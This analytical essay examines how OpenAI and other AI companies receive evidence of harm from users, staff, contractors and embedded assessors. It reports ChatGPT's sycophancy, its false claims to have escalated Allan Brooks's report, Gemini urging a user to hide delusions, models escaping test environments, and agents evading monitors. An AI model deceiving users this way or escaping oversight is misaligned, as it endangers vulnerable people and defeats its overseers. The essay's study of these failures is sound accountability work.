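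Lambert rejects the suspicion that OpenAI made the model flattering on purpose. People who train model behaviour at several AI companies had told him they weren't thinking about keeping users at all, and he attributes the failure to errors in training and evaluation. This need not contradict the employees who spoke to the *New York Times*. If engineers produce many candidate models without considering return visits, and the company then picks the one that brings the most people back, it will tend to pick flattering models even though nobody set out to make one.

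### Preference data and testimony

The users in the A/B test influenced the launch without saying how the model affected their lives. They supplied preference data, meaning records of what people chose or did, which the company adds up. Testimony is a person's own statement about what happened to them or to someone they know. A user who suspects that the chatbot is reinforcing a delusion can't report it through an A/B test. The user can write a letter, and can raise something in it that nobody at the company has thought of, but an employee has to read it.

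Preference data is much better evidence of what most users like, but it is poor evidence of rare harm, even in a large test. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. At that rate, an A/B test of 20,000 people would include about 30 of them. If all 30 stopped using ChatGPT in distress, the return rate would fall by 0.15 percentage points, and a mild liking for flattery among everyone else could easily hide the drop.

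OpenAI therefore ranked users' preferences above the judgement of its own experts, but the review did not include users' statements about harm. Favouring the preferences looks like a reversal of Becker's argument, since it put information from the people at the bottom above the views of professionals.

The reversal is smaller than it seems, though. The A/B result resembled the summary that reaches Becker's prison warden, and the testers were like his guard, with first-hand experience but no figures. The users had no say in what the company measured or how it read the results. Becker's point about information fits this decision fairly well, but his point about moral duty has less support, because neither OpenAI nor the employees describe anyone who thought it disloyal to doubt the A/B test.

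There is also little sign that managers discounted the testers because of their rank. OpenAI calls them experienced model designers, and it considered withholding the update on their word alone. Lambert's explanation is that researchers and engineers are trained to trust measurements over gut feeling. That seems right but incomplete, because the measurements also supported launching, which suited the company commercially. We can't tell from this case whether managers were deferring to the numbers or wanted to launch anyway.

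Users' statements did count once the update was public. Numerous embarrassing public complaints helped to reverse the launch within a few days, whereas private emails to executives in March had not prevented it. However, most of the public complaints were that the chatbot had become absurd and annoying, not that it had injured anyone.

### The study of heavy users

OpenAI already had some evidence about injury when it launched the April update. In March it had published a study with the MIT Media Lab, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), which combined an analysis of real use with an experiment. For the analysis, the researchers ran automated classifiers over more than three million conversations, looking for signs such as loneliness or the use of pet names, and collected 4,076 survey responses. These signs were rare in most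 users' conversations, but they appeared in more than half of the conversations of a small number of users.

The researchers recruited 2,539 people for the experiment, and 981 completed it. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, an engaging voice or a more distant voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or none set). Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. The companion paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports more than 300,000 messages.

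On average, participants ended the month less lonely, but they also socialised less. Those who used ChatGPT most had less contact with other people, more dependence and more problematic use than the others. The *New York Times* reported that voice made no difference, but Phang and colleagues reported mixed results. Voice users did better than text users after allowing for time spent, but long use of the distant voice was associated with less socialising and more problematic use.

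The finding on heavy users is weaker than a typical experimental result because the researchers randomised the voice and the topic but not the amount of use. Loneliness may have led people to use ChatGPT more, rather than the other way round, and participants who were lonelier at the start tended to have worse outcomes. Every group used ChatGPT, so the study couldn't compare them with people who didn't. The heaviest-using tenth was also only about 98 people.

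The study gave some of the safety researchers the idea of prompting people in very long sessions to take a break. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers were unsure how hard to push the product team for it. Three employees said some colleagues considered the study too small and not rigorously designed. The idea lapsed until months later, after reports of severe effects on users had appeared.

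The critics had a point about the design, but a reminder is easy to build and remove, and arguably needs less proof than a drug or a ban would. The company also applied a looser standard to the April update, which increased use and went ahead on evidence that people liked it. The proposed reminder, which might have reduced use, faced doubts about whether the harm was real. The A/B test may well have been the better experiment, but it did not measure well-being.

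The episode also suggests who ranks higher inside the company. Researchers who hesitate to press a product team presumably expect to lose the dispute, at least when it concerns features. But they never insisted, so nobody knows whether managers would have backed them.

### What OpenAI promised, and what it tests now

In its May 2025 account, OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to block releases over behaviour and personality problems based on qualitative signals, even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to give hands-on checks more weight, add sycophancy tests to the review, and in some cases let volunteers try a model early and give direct feedback. These early trials would let users give their views before a launch instead of only contributing clicks. Employees can cite the commitment to block releases when a harm falls outside the Preparedness Framework, but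 OpenAI did not specify what a model must do to pass.

OpenAI introduced the sycophancy test quickly. Its *GPT-5 System Card*, published in August 2025, reports a score of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 chat model, where lower is better. OpenAI also measured sycophancy in early A/B tests and found that it had fallen by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones. This was an improvement on April, when the A/B tests could show that users liked a reply but not that it flattered them.

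OpenAI took longer to test for emotional reliance. When it released GPT-5 in August, it still described emotional dependency as hard to measure. In October, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported results from new tests of the August and October versions of the model. The August version gave acceptable replies in 50.7% of the cases on emotional reliance and 27.3% of those involving signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. The October version scored 97.6% and 92.6%. OpenAI had built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the older version was bound to do poorly and the scores are weak evidence of how the models performed in ordinary use. Even so, the company had named emotional over-reliance as a safety concern in May and then released GPT-5 without these tests.

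OpenAI said in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety testing, and it has done so in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), *GPT-5.6* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) all include results from long conversations with simulated users. These are better suited than single questions to testing for a harm that develops slowly.

OpenAI's sycophancy results have become harder to find. The GPT-5.6 card has no section on sycophancy, and OpenAI reports no score for it in the safety section of the GPT-5.5 Instant card or in the sections on safety, health and alignment for Astra. The company may well test for it without publishing the results. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents an OpenAI test of how well models follow the whole Model Spec, but the test has 596 prompts for 225 points, fewer than three per point on average,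 and Guo and Wolfe call the result low-resolution. They add that OpenAI uses more detailed tests to inform release decisions.

A broad average can hide high rates of a problem in particular subjects. In a passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude was sycophantic in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, and described these two subjects as exceptions.

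OpenAI now tests for emotional reliance, but it is less clear whether a bad result can stop a launch. The May 2025 promise implies that it can. But OpenAI gives no pass mark beside the results, and in the Astra card it uses "blocking" for alignment tests that a model must pass before wider use inside the company. The GPT-5.6 release in August 2026 shows how much discretion OpenAI still has. In the simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of unsafe messages rose from 3.3% for the previous model to 9.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant change. OpenAI released the model, saying that it had seen no increase in undesirable replies during online experiments and would investigate the discrepancy.

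As in April 2025, OpenAI gave live data more weight than a warning from another part of its review. This time it checked the live data for bad replies rather than for signs that users were pleased. The simulated conversations were deliberately difficult, so the online result may be the better guide to ordinary use. But dangerous conversations are rare, and a small experiment could miss even a threefold rise. OpenAI did not say how large its experiments were.

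Users' preferences still influence decisions about safety features. When OpenAI added summaries that help ChatGPT recognise risks building up over time, it checked whether they made ordinary conversations worse, and reported that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without them.

OpenAI now uses users' reports to test factual accuracy. In all three 2026 cards, it reports tests on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, and for Astra it also measured whether the model repeated the error the user had reported. The company does not describe its tests of mental health and emotional reliance as built from users' reports. Reports of factual errors are easier to use because a grading model can look up the right answer on the web, which it can't do to find out whether a month of conversations made somebody ill.

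## What happens to a user's complaint

A complaint can change a model only if it reaches someone who trains or tests models, or someone who manages those people. Users rarely know anyone in these roles, but they can press a button, fill in a form or write to the help desk. Whoever receives the complaint then has to recognise that it is about the model's behaviour and pass it on.

Some accounts of harm never become complaints. The Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), an investigation for the *Observer*, describes Jim, a 51-year-old sign-maker from the west of England who talked for hours at a time to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. He stopped sleeping, and in April 2025 doctors detained him in a psychiatric hospital. Jim suspected the chatbot, but he couldn't make his family or doctors understand him. His relatives encouraged him to use his laptop because nothing else kept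 him still, and the hospital let him keep his devices. It took months for anyone to make the connection. Someone in that state is unlikely to send a company a useful report, so most reports that do arrive probably come from relatives or people who have recovered.

### Allan Brooks's report to OpenAI

Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, was well placed to report what had happened to him. In spring 2025 he talked with ChatGPT for 300 hours over about three weeks, in a conversation of more than a million words, according to Nolan's *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (2025). ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered a powerful mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on him. He escaped the delusion with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini, and he had kept the whole transcript.

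Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, later studied that transcript with Brooks's permission. His *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025) describes how Brooks tried to warn the company so it could protect other users.

Brooks first told ChatGPT that someone needed to report the conversation to OpenAI. It replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now". When he doubted this, it said that his distress had automatically triggered a flag and that it had manually triggered another. A few hours later he asked about his report, and ChatGPT told him that the conversation was awaiting human review as a serious incident.

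ChatGPT had made all of this up. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot request a human review and cannot see whether automatic systems have flagged a conversation. Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, told Nolan that the replies were so convincing that he wondered whether the company had added the ability since he left.

A more trusting user would have stopped there, believing that OpenAI had the report. Adler mentions another man in distress, shot dead by police in April 2025, who had believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives.

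Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team. He described a severe psychological effect, offered the transcripts and explained that ChatGPT had encouraged him to build science-fiction weapons and contact government agencies. After automated screening, he received a personal reply about how to change the name ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him.

Brooks asked whether anyone had read his email, called it "a serious report of psychological harm" and asked support to pass it to the trust and safety team or the lawyers. In its next reply, support explained that chatbots can state false things as fact and encouraged him to press the thumbs-down button on bad answers. He wrote again with more detail and files full of excerpts, but support still did not engage with them.

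If Brooks had followed the advice about the button, his testimony would have reached OpenAI as preference data. The data would have shown a vote against one reply, or against a few hundred, but not that the replies had together convinced him that he was saving the world.

OpenAI also had tools that could have detected the problem without Brooks. It had built classifiers, programs that label text automatically, for its research with MIT and had released them to the public. Months later, Adler ran them on Brooks's transcript, and Futurism reported that on one measure they flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages. This does not mean that OpenAI was alerted in May, and the company had not said whether it used the classifiers on live conversations. The percentage would also be more informative alongside the rate for ordinary conversations, because a classifier that flags most chats cannot single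 out the harmful ones. Adler thought the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress. The statement did not mention the support team.

Brooks's report is an informative case for Becker's argument because it was a well-documented account from someone near the bottom of the hierarchy. There is little sign that anyone weighed what he wrote, so it is hard to say that OpenAI disbelieved him. The quality of his evidence couldn't help him because he lacked the right to be heard.

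Rank may still have played a part. Adler wrote to OpenAI about the same conversation and got a direct answer. But he had asked a simple factual question, and companies have good reason to answer a former employee who is writing about them. A professor who sent Brooks's email to the same support address might have received the same advice about personalisation.

### The emails to Sam Altman

About two months earlier, in March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders had received a wave of puzzling emails from other users, who felt that ChatGPT understood them better than any human being and was telling them cosmic secrets. Altman passed the emails to several senior colleagues and told them to find out what was going on. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this "got it on our radar" as a new kind of behaviour.

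These senders had no more standing than Brooks, and their emails were probably weaker evidence of harm than his, since many of the senders seem to have been delighted. They got further because they wrote to someone who could assign staff to the problem. Once Altman forwarded the emails, the people reading them were also answering a request from their chief executive, which gave the emails more weight than the senders could have given them.

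The emails seem to have had a limited effect. OpenAI still launched its sycophantic update in April. The replies Brooks received from support gave no hint that anyone had told the agents to watch for letters like his, although the agents may have been told and not recognized his as one.

In June, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave an internal talk about his team's work to make ChatGPT safe for vulnerable users. Colleagues then contacted him on Slack or came up to him at lunch, and some told him about the difficult experiences of relatives and friends. A user who knew an OpenAI employee could therefore reach the head of safety systems through that employee, while Brooks, with his files, was writing to the help desk.

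### What the investigators were looking for

OpenAI had an investigations team that searched users' conversations for trouble, so in principle it could have found cases like Brooks's even if no one had complained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in early 2025 the team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and, because the law required it, child exploitation material. It was not yet looking for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

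The team was looking for users who broke the rules, so it could miss a man who had broken none but believed he had found a world-changing formula. The safety frameworks have the same gap.

The choice of searches also affected how complaints looked to support staff. Nobody had counted such conversations, so a support agent could not have checked whether Brooks's case was one of five or one of 50,000, and each complaint could seem like an isolated case. OpenAI had begun to search for discussions of suicide and self-harm by November 2025, and it published its first prevalence estimates in October of that year.

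### The channels open in late 2026

OpenAI now has several ways to learn that its model has harmed someone, and they differ in how directly they feed into its tests:

| Channel at OpenAI | What reaches the company | Link to evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Rating buttons and error flags | A verdict on a single reply | Direct: ratings count in A/B tests, and OpenAI tests new models on conversations that users flagged for factual errors |
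| Support tickets and reporting forms | The user's own account | Indirect: they may help OpenAI detect a safety incident, and it may use investigations of serious incidents when it analyses risks |
| Contractors who read conversations | Ratings and criticism of ChatGPT's replies | Press reports give model evaluation as a purpose |
| AI judges that scan conversations | Suspected faults, with quotations and the apparent effect on the user | Direct: the judges assess how the model behaves in real use |
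| Reviewers of threats | Conversations in which a user may be planning to hurt other people | The reviewers' published powers are to act on the user, by banning the account or bringing in the police |

Support, the channel that lets users explain what happened to them, is less closely linked to the tests than the rating buttons are. OpenAI's promise in its Frontier Governance Framework also depends on someone first treating a letter as a possible safety incident, which support agents did not do with Brooks's letter in 2025.

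AI companies also pay bounties to outsiders who report faults. A bounty suits a security researcher who can reproduce the fault on request, but a user whose delusion grew over three weeks can't repeat the experience for a reviewer.

The contractors' work became public in September 2026. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported from leaked documents and real prompts that OpenAI hires hundreds of contractors to read users' conversations with ChatGPT, sometimes whole ones. The contractors rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies, and according to the documents they train it to be less sycophantic and not to present itself as human. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) describes the purpose as model evaluation.

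Contractors read conversations like Brooks's, and their judgements help to change the model. But users are not addressing their complaints to these contractors, and someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably don't imagine a contractor reading what they write. The contractor judges whether the reply is good and may never learn what the user did next.

The contractors see no usernames, but according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026), they may see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user. The summary makes the privacy problem worse because it can reveal a good deal about someone even without a name. It could also help a contractor notice a change in the user that developed over weeks and would not show in a single conversation.

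Even hundreds of contractors can read only a small fraction of conversations. If 500 contractors each read 100 conversations a day, five days a week, they would read 250,000 a week. If each of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users had only one conversation that week, the contractors would see one in 3,600. That may be enough to find common faults in the replies, but it is a poor way to find a particular person in trouble. Users can also opt out, though IBTimes UK notes that opting out does not remove eligible chats from before that point.

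AI judges can cover far more. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes models that review millions of conversations, explain what went wrong and quote the evidence. In some cases, users had explicitly described the fault in the chat. Brooks first tried to report ChatGPT in a message to ChatGPT itself, and such a message could now in principle reach the company this way. OpenAI adds that starting from the effect on users could reveal areas where its Model Spec gives less guidance. This comes close to making users' experience a test, but how much it helps them depends on what the company does with the findings.

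Anthropic and Google have rating buttons and support pages too. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it uses human review to improve its models. It has also measured sycophancy in users' conversations by subject, including spirituality and relationships. A company can do this without waiting for complaints.

Luke Nicholls, a doctoral researcher at the City University of New York, simulated a user with growing delusions and found that Gemini told the user to hide them from his family and his psychiatrist. Google told the *Observer* that it could not fully assess the claim because it had not seen the conversations or the prompt. That was fair, but any user who complains may face the same condition, and could meet it only by handing over some of the most private things they have ever written. Brooks offered to share his conversations, but this did not help him.

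### Why the companies read so little

Adler had some sympathy for OpenAI, noting that it receives an enormous number of questions and that many of its support staff are not equipped to deal with people in crisis. If one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users wrote to support, the team would receive 90,000 messages a week. At ten minutes each, answering them would take about 375 full-time staff. Most of the messages would presumably be about passwords and payments, and an agent who spends the day on those may well mistake a message about ChatGPT's personality for a question about settings.

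This explanation fits the first reply to Brooks well but the later ones less well, because by then he had told the agents that they had misunderstood him and had named the teams he wanted to reach. Support staff would not need psychiatric training to forward an email that reports psychological harm. OpenAI's own models can sort text by subject, so picking out such emails should cost little, though answering them well would cost more.

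Privacy is a stronger reason for restraint. When the *New York Times* demanded 20 million conversations for its lawsuit against OpenAI, the company replied that it treats this data as among the most sensitive in a person's digital life. It plans to detect safety problems automatically and escalate only serious misuse and critical risks to a small, vetted team. In August 2026 it introduced Private Safety Processing, a system for detecting misuse without exposing customers' conversations (The American Bazaar, *OpenAI unveils new safety system to prevent misuse of customer data*, 2026).

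The more a company relies on automatic detection, the more likely it is to miss harms it hasn't chosen to detect. A classifier for fraud won't flag a delusion however many conversations it scans, though a person checking the same conversations for fraud might notice one. Complaints are especially valuable because privacy limits how much strangers should read, and users who send a complaint have already consented to someone reading it.

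OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* explains that when the company detects a user who is planning to harm others, a small team reviews the conversation and can ban the account. It says ChatGPT responds to users who express suicidal intent by directing them to professional help, such as a crisis line. OpenAI has since added alerts to parents whose children indicate plans to harm themselves.

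Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who have to go through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up. One reviewer felt as if she were reading diaries for a living.

### Warnings from staff and outside researchers

Managers may also overrule the employees who read the conversations. In June 2025 a user in Canada described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days, and OpenAI's systems flagged the account. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, about a dozen employees discussed the messages, and some urged senior managers to contact the police. The managers decided against it, and OpenAI suspended the account.

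On 10 February 2026 the same user became the suspect in a shooting at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Eight people died and at least 25 were wounded. OpenAI contacted the police after it learned of the attack. A spokeswoman said the earlier activity had not met the company's threshold for a referral, which was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

The attack came about eight months after the messages, so the managers may have applied the word "imminent" correctly. They also had reason to be cautious. Suppose 5,000 users a year write about violence in this way and two of them later attack someone. A company that refers all 5,000 sends the police to 4,998 people who would have hurt nobody, some of them ill or frightened. The employees who wanted to call the police may have seen something that distinguished these messages from the rest, but outsiders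 can't judge that without reading them.

OpenAI's staff have sometimes had more success. In 2020, the app Replika used OpenAI's technology to offer artificial companions, and distressed users wrote on public forums that they needed theirs to manage depression. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She and others argued that Replika's use of the technology was risky, while some colleagues replied that adults should be free to do what they liked. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content.

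Krueger turned a worry about vulnerable users into a test of the model. Nobody seems to have done the same with Brooks's letter in 2025. The remedy was also fairly easy for OpenAI to adopt, because it restricted other companies' products at a time when OpenAI had no chatbot of its own to sell. Krueger later told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

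The warnings before the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 had less effect. Months earlier, two employees had emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not doing enough about security. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reports that the executives ignored the warnings and told the employees that testing had to proceed as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. In July, OpenAI's models escaped their testing environments and attacked other organisations. The company announced its pause in training in August, and the public learned of the emails at the end of September.

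Outside researchers met a similar response when they reported several security flaws at OpenAI. The company at first dismissed their reports, according to The New York Times. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the issues people report.

These employees were far better placed than Brooks to be heard. They understood the systems, they could write to the executives directly, and the danger they described was much closer than his to those in OpenAI's safety framework. The executives reportedly responded about the schedule and did not dispute the danger. Similarly, the physicians in Becker's medical school story accepted the diagnosis but were unwilling to do what it required. The case therefore supports the cost explanation at least as well as it supports the hierarchy of credibility.

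Both this case and Tumbler Ridge look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time. Reporters look for the warnings that preceded a disaster, but a large company also receives many that come to nothing. To judge whether OpenAI's managers discount warnings too heavily, an outsider would also need to see the warnings that proved wrong.

Some OpenAI staff may now be less willing to give warnings. A week after the company fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni, they wrote to its safety oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. All three had worked on safety and alignment, and two had taken part in the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. They write that employees had been able to raise concerns and disagree openly, and that the abrupt dismissals have made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They are describing their own firing, and they acknowledge that other versions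 of events are circulating. If they are right about the fear, it could also affect users, because a complaint from outside needs an employee willing to argue for it.

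## Who is invited to give evidence

When a company invites a witness, someone there expects to hear from them, which removes the obstacle that stopped Allan Brooks. The influence of the evidence then depends on who chose the witness, what the witness may see, whether they may publish, who can redact the text, and whether the company has to answer. Frontier AI companies offer very different terms to testing organisations, expert advisers, contract workers and members of the public.

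### What assessors could publish in 2025

Independent assessors get the best terms, and those terms have improved quickly. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the older arrangement, under which outside organisations tested early versions of GPT-5 for dangerous abilities, such as hacking and planning laboratory work, and for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. The organisations signed non-disclosure agreements and needed OpenAI's approval before publishing. OpenAI offered all of them payment, which some declined, and said that no payment depended on the results.

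OpenAI also published extracts from its contracts, which classify both the outputs of an unreleased model and the terms of the agreement itself as confidential. An assessor could therefore need permission to tell readers which restrictions it was under.

OpenAI did answer one group of assessors in detail. Before it released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain, it asked outsiders to review its method for estimating how dangerous malicious users could make the model. It then recorded which of their recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had rejected the others. The contract extracts contain no general duty to respond to assessors in this way.

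### Anthropic's terms for METR

Early in 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk that AI agents working inside these companies would act against their developers' wishes. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

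Anthropic went further in the autumn. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions within categories it defined in advance, and it decides whether a passage falls into one.

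Anthropic has compared the arrangement to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. The comparison is generous, since a government sends the examiners and the banks can't remove them. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also doubted METR's independence. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argued that the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw.

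METR's first reports that autumn, on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, give some evidence on both points. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But they also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, a finding that an assessor too friendly to disagree would not have published.

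The redactions are more troubling. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a wider right than the one it announced in October. Anthropic used it to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still give its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and print a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

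Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the information could accelerate other AI developers. That is a serious reason in this case, because a detailed account of how one company speeds up its research could help its rivals do the same. But readers have to take METR's word for much of the argument. When a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December to provide the full report or the missing information, but accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

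METR's six employees now have a fuller picture of Anthropic than a parliamentary committee does, so their access has created a new rank in Becker's hierarchy. The public has to decide whether to believe METR without being able to check what it says.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

Sam Altman promised employee-like access in September too. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the four organisations that would come in. Details of their terms come mainly from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes OpenAI and Apollo at length.

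| Assessor | What it examines | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, some of them unreleased; training data, test results and monitoring records; approved employees | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and graded error); later, probably, OpenAI's monitoring | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Its findings, subject to redactions and requests for delay |
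| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended task) | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and some safety documents | A report on released models only, subject to redactions |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model while OpenAI trains it | The model's internal workings | Findings as the work goes on, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

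OpenAI chose all four, and it also approves individual Transluce staff, whom it can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, made the same complaint about the whole programme in MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the assessors seemed to have real permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it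 expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

Apollo's rules about OpenAI's employees matter most for accounts of harm. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In Becker's terms, the employee is a subordinate and OpenAI is the superordinate. Apollo can publish what the subordinate tells it only if the superordinate formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

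There are decent reasons for the rule. Employees can be mistaken or accidentally pass on trade secrets, and Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. But the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed said their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Frightened employees are unlikely to approach an assessor who has to tell the company they did so.

OpenAI is not allowed to ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how redactions affect its conclusions, which is a clear improvement on the 2025 contracts. Transluce can do the same. Its complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the people who oversee the company would still see any evidence redacted from the public version.

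The terms Transluce lists set out how to dispute access and redactions, but don't include a promise to fix what it finds. An assessor's findings can still have an effect. When METR tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents earlier in the autumn, it found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitors and learned that the company had not been monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the test began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs of its most capable models.

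### The harms that assessors look for

All four OpenAI assessments concern whether models can escape the control of the people who train them. METR's work at Anthropic concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's other evaluators include SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. These subjects are close to the dangers listed in the safety frameworks, so the assessors mostly check the companies' answers to questions the companies had already chosen.

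Transluce's work is the most relevant to the 800 imagined letters about delusions, because it will examine manipulation, among other behaviours. But Transluce will be judging the quality of OpenAI's tests, so the letters would matter only if it thought to ask whether the tests covered harms like those in the letters.

This focus follows from assessors' own case for embedding. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Both are good reasons to let assessors see training and internal use. But harm from long conversations mostly happens after release, in people's homes, and working inside OpenAI does not bring an assessor any closer to it.

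A company could invite assessors for that kind of harm as well. Before launching GPT-5, OpenAI asked a panel of biology specialists to try their own scenarios on a version of the model that would answer any request, and to score how much it would help a novice. Psychiatrists could similarly test a model with simulated patients over several weeks. If they had a right to publish like Apollo's, their findings would be harder to ignore than private advice.

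### The well-being council and adult mode

OpenAI takes private advice on mental health. In October 2025 it set up an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, whose eight members work on subjects such as psychiatry, child development and the effects of technology. OpenAI says the council and the company's Global Physician Network help guide its work on mental health. OpenAI picked the council's members, and said when it announced the council that it would remain responsible for its own decisions.

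The council's best-known advice was about adult mode, a plan to let verified adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. Altman had announced the plan in the same month as the council. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the advisers opposed it early in 2026, warning that users might become emotionally dependent and that children might get past the age checks. OpenAI postponed the launch, and in March the *Financial Times* reported that it had shelved the plan indefinitely.

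The order of events is weak evidence that the council persuaded OpenAI. The company reportedly carried on with the plan at first, and it had other reasons to hesitate, including the difficulty of telling adults from teenagers. OpenAI had chosen these eminent advisers itself and had asked them about this subject, so if rank alone decided whom the company believed, their objection should have settled the matter at once.

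The public learned of the disagreement from reporters. An assessor with Apollo's terms could have published the objection and OpenAI's response. An adviser whose objections stay private can resign or talk to the press, but either may end their influence.

### What contract workers have said

Contract workers who rate and label text see more of a model's output than most employees do. The company or a staffing firm chooses them and tells them what to look for. It asks for their ratings but usually requires them to keep their work secret, so their own accounts tend to reach the public through leaks and interviews, as with the documents about Project Lily.

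Some of these accounts concern injuries from the work. In January 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that OpenAI had used workers in Kenya, employed by the outsourcing firm Sama for less than $2 an hour, to label descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and self-harm. OpenAI needed the labels to train a filter to protect ChatGPT's users from such text. One worker told Perrigo that he had suffered recurring visions after reading a passage about the abuse of a child. A test of the filter would measure how much abusive text it caught, but not how the labelling affected him.

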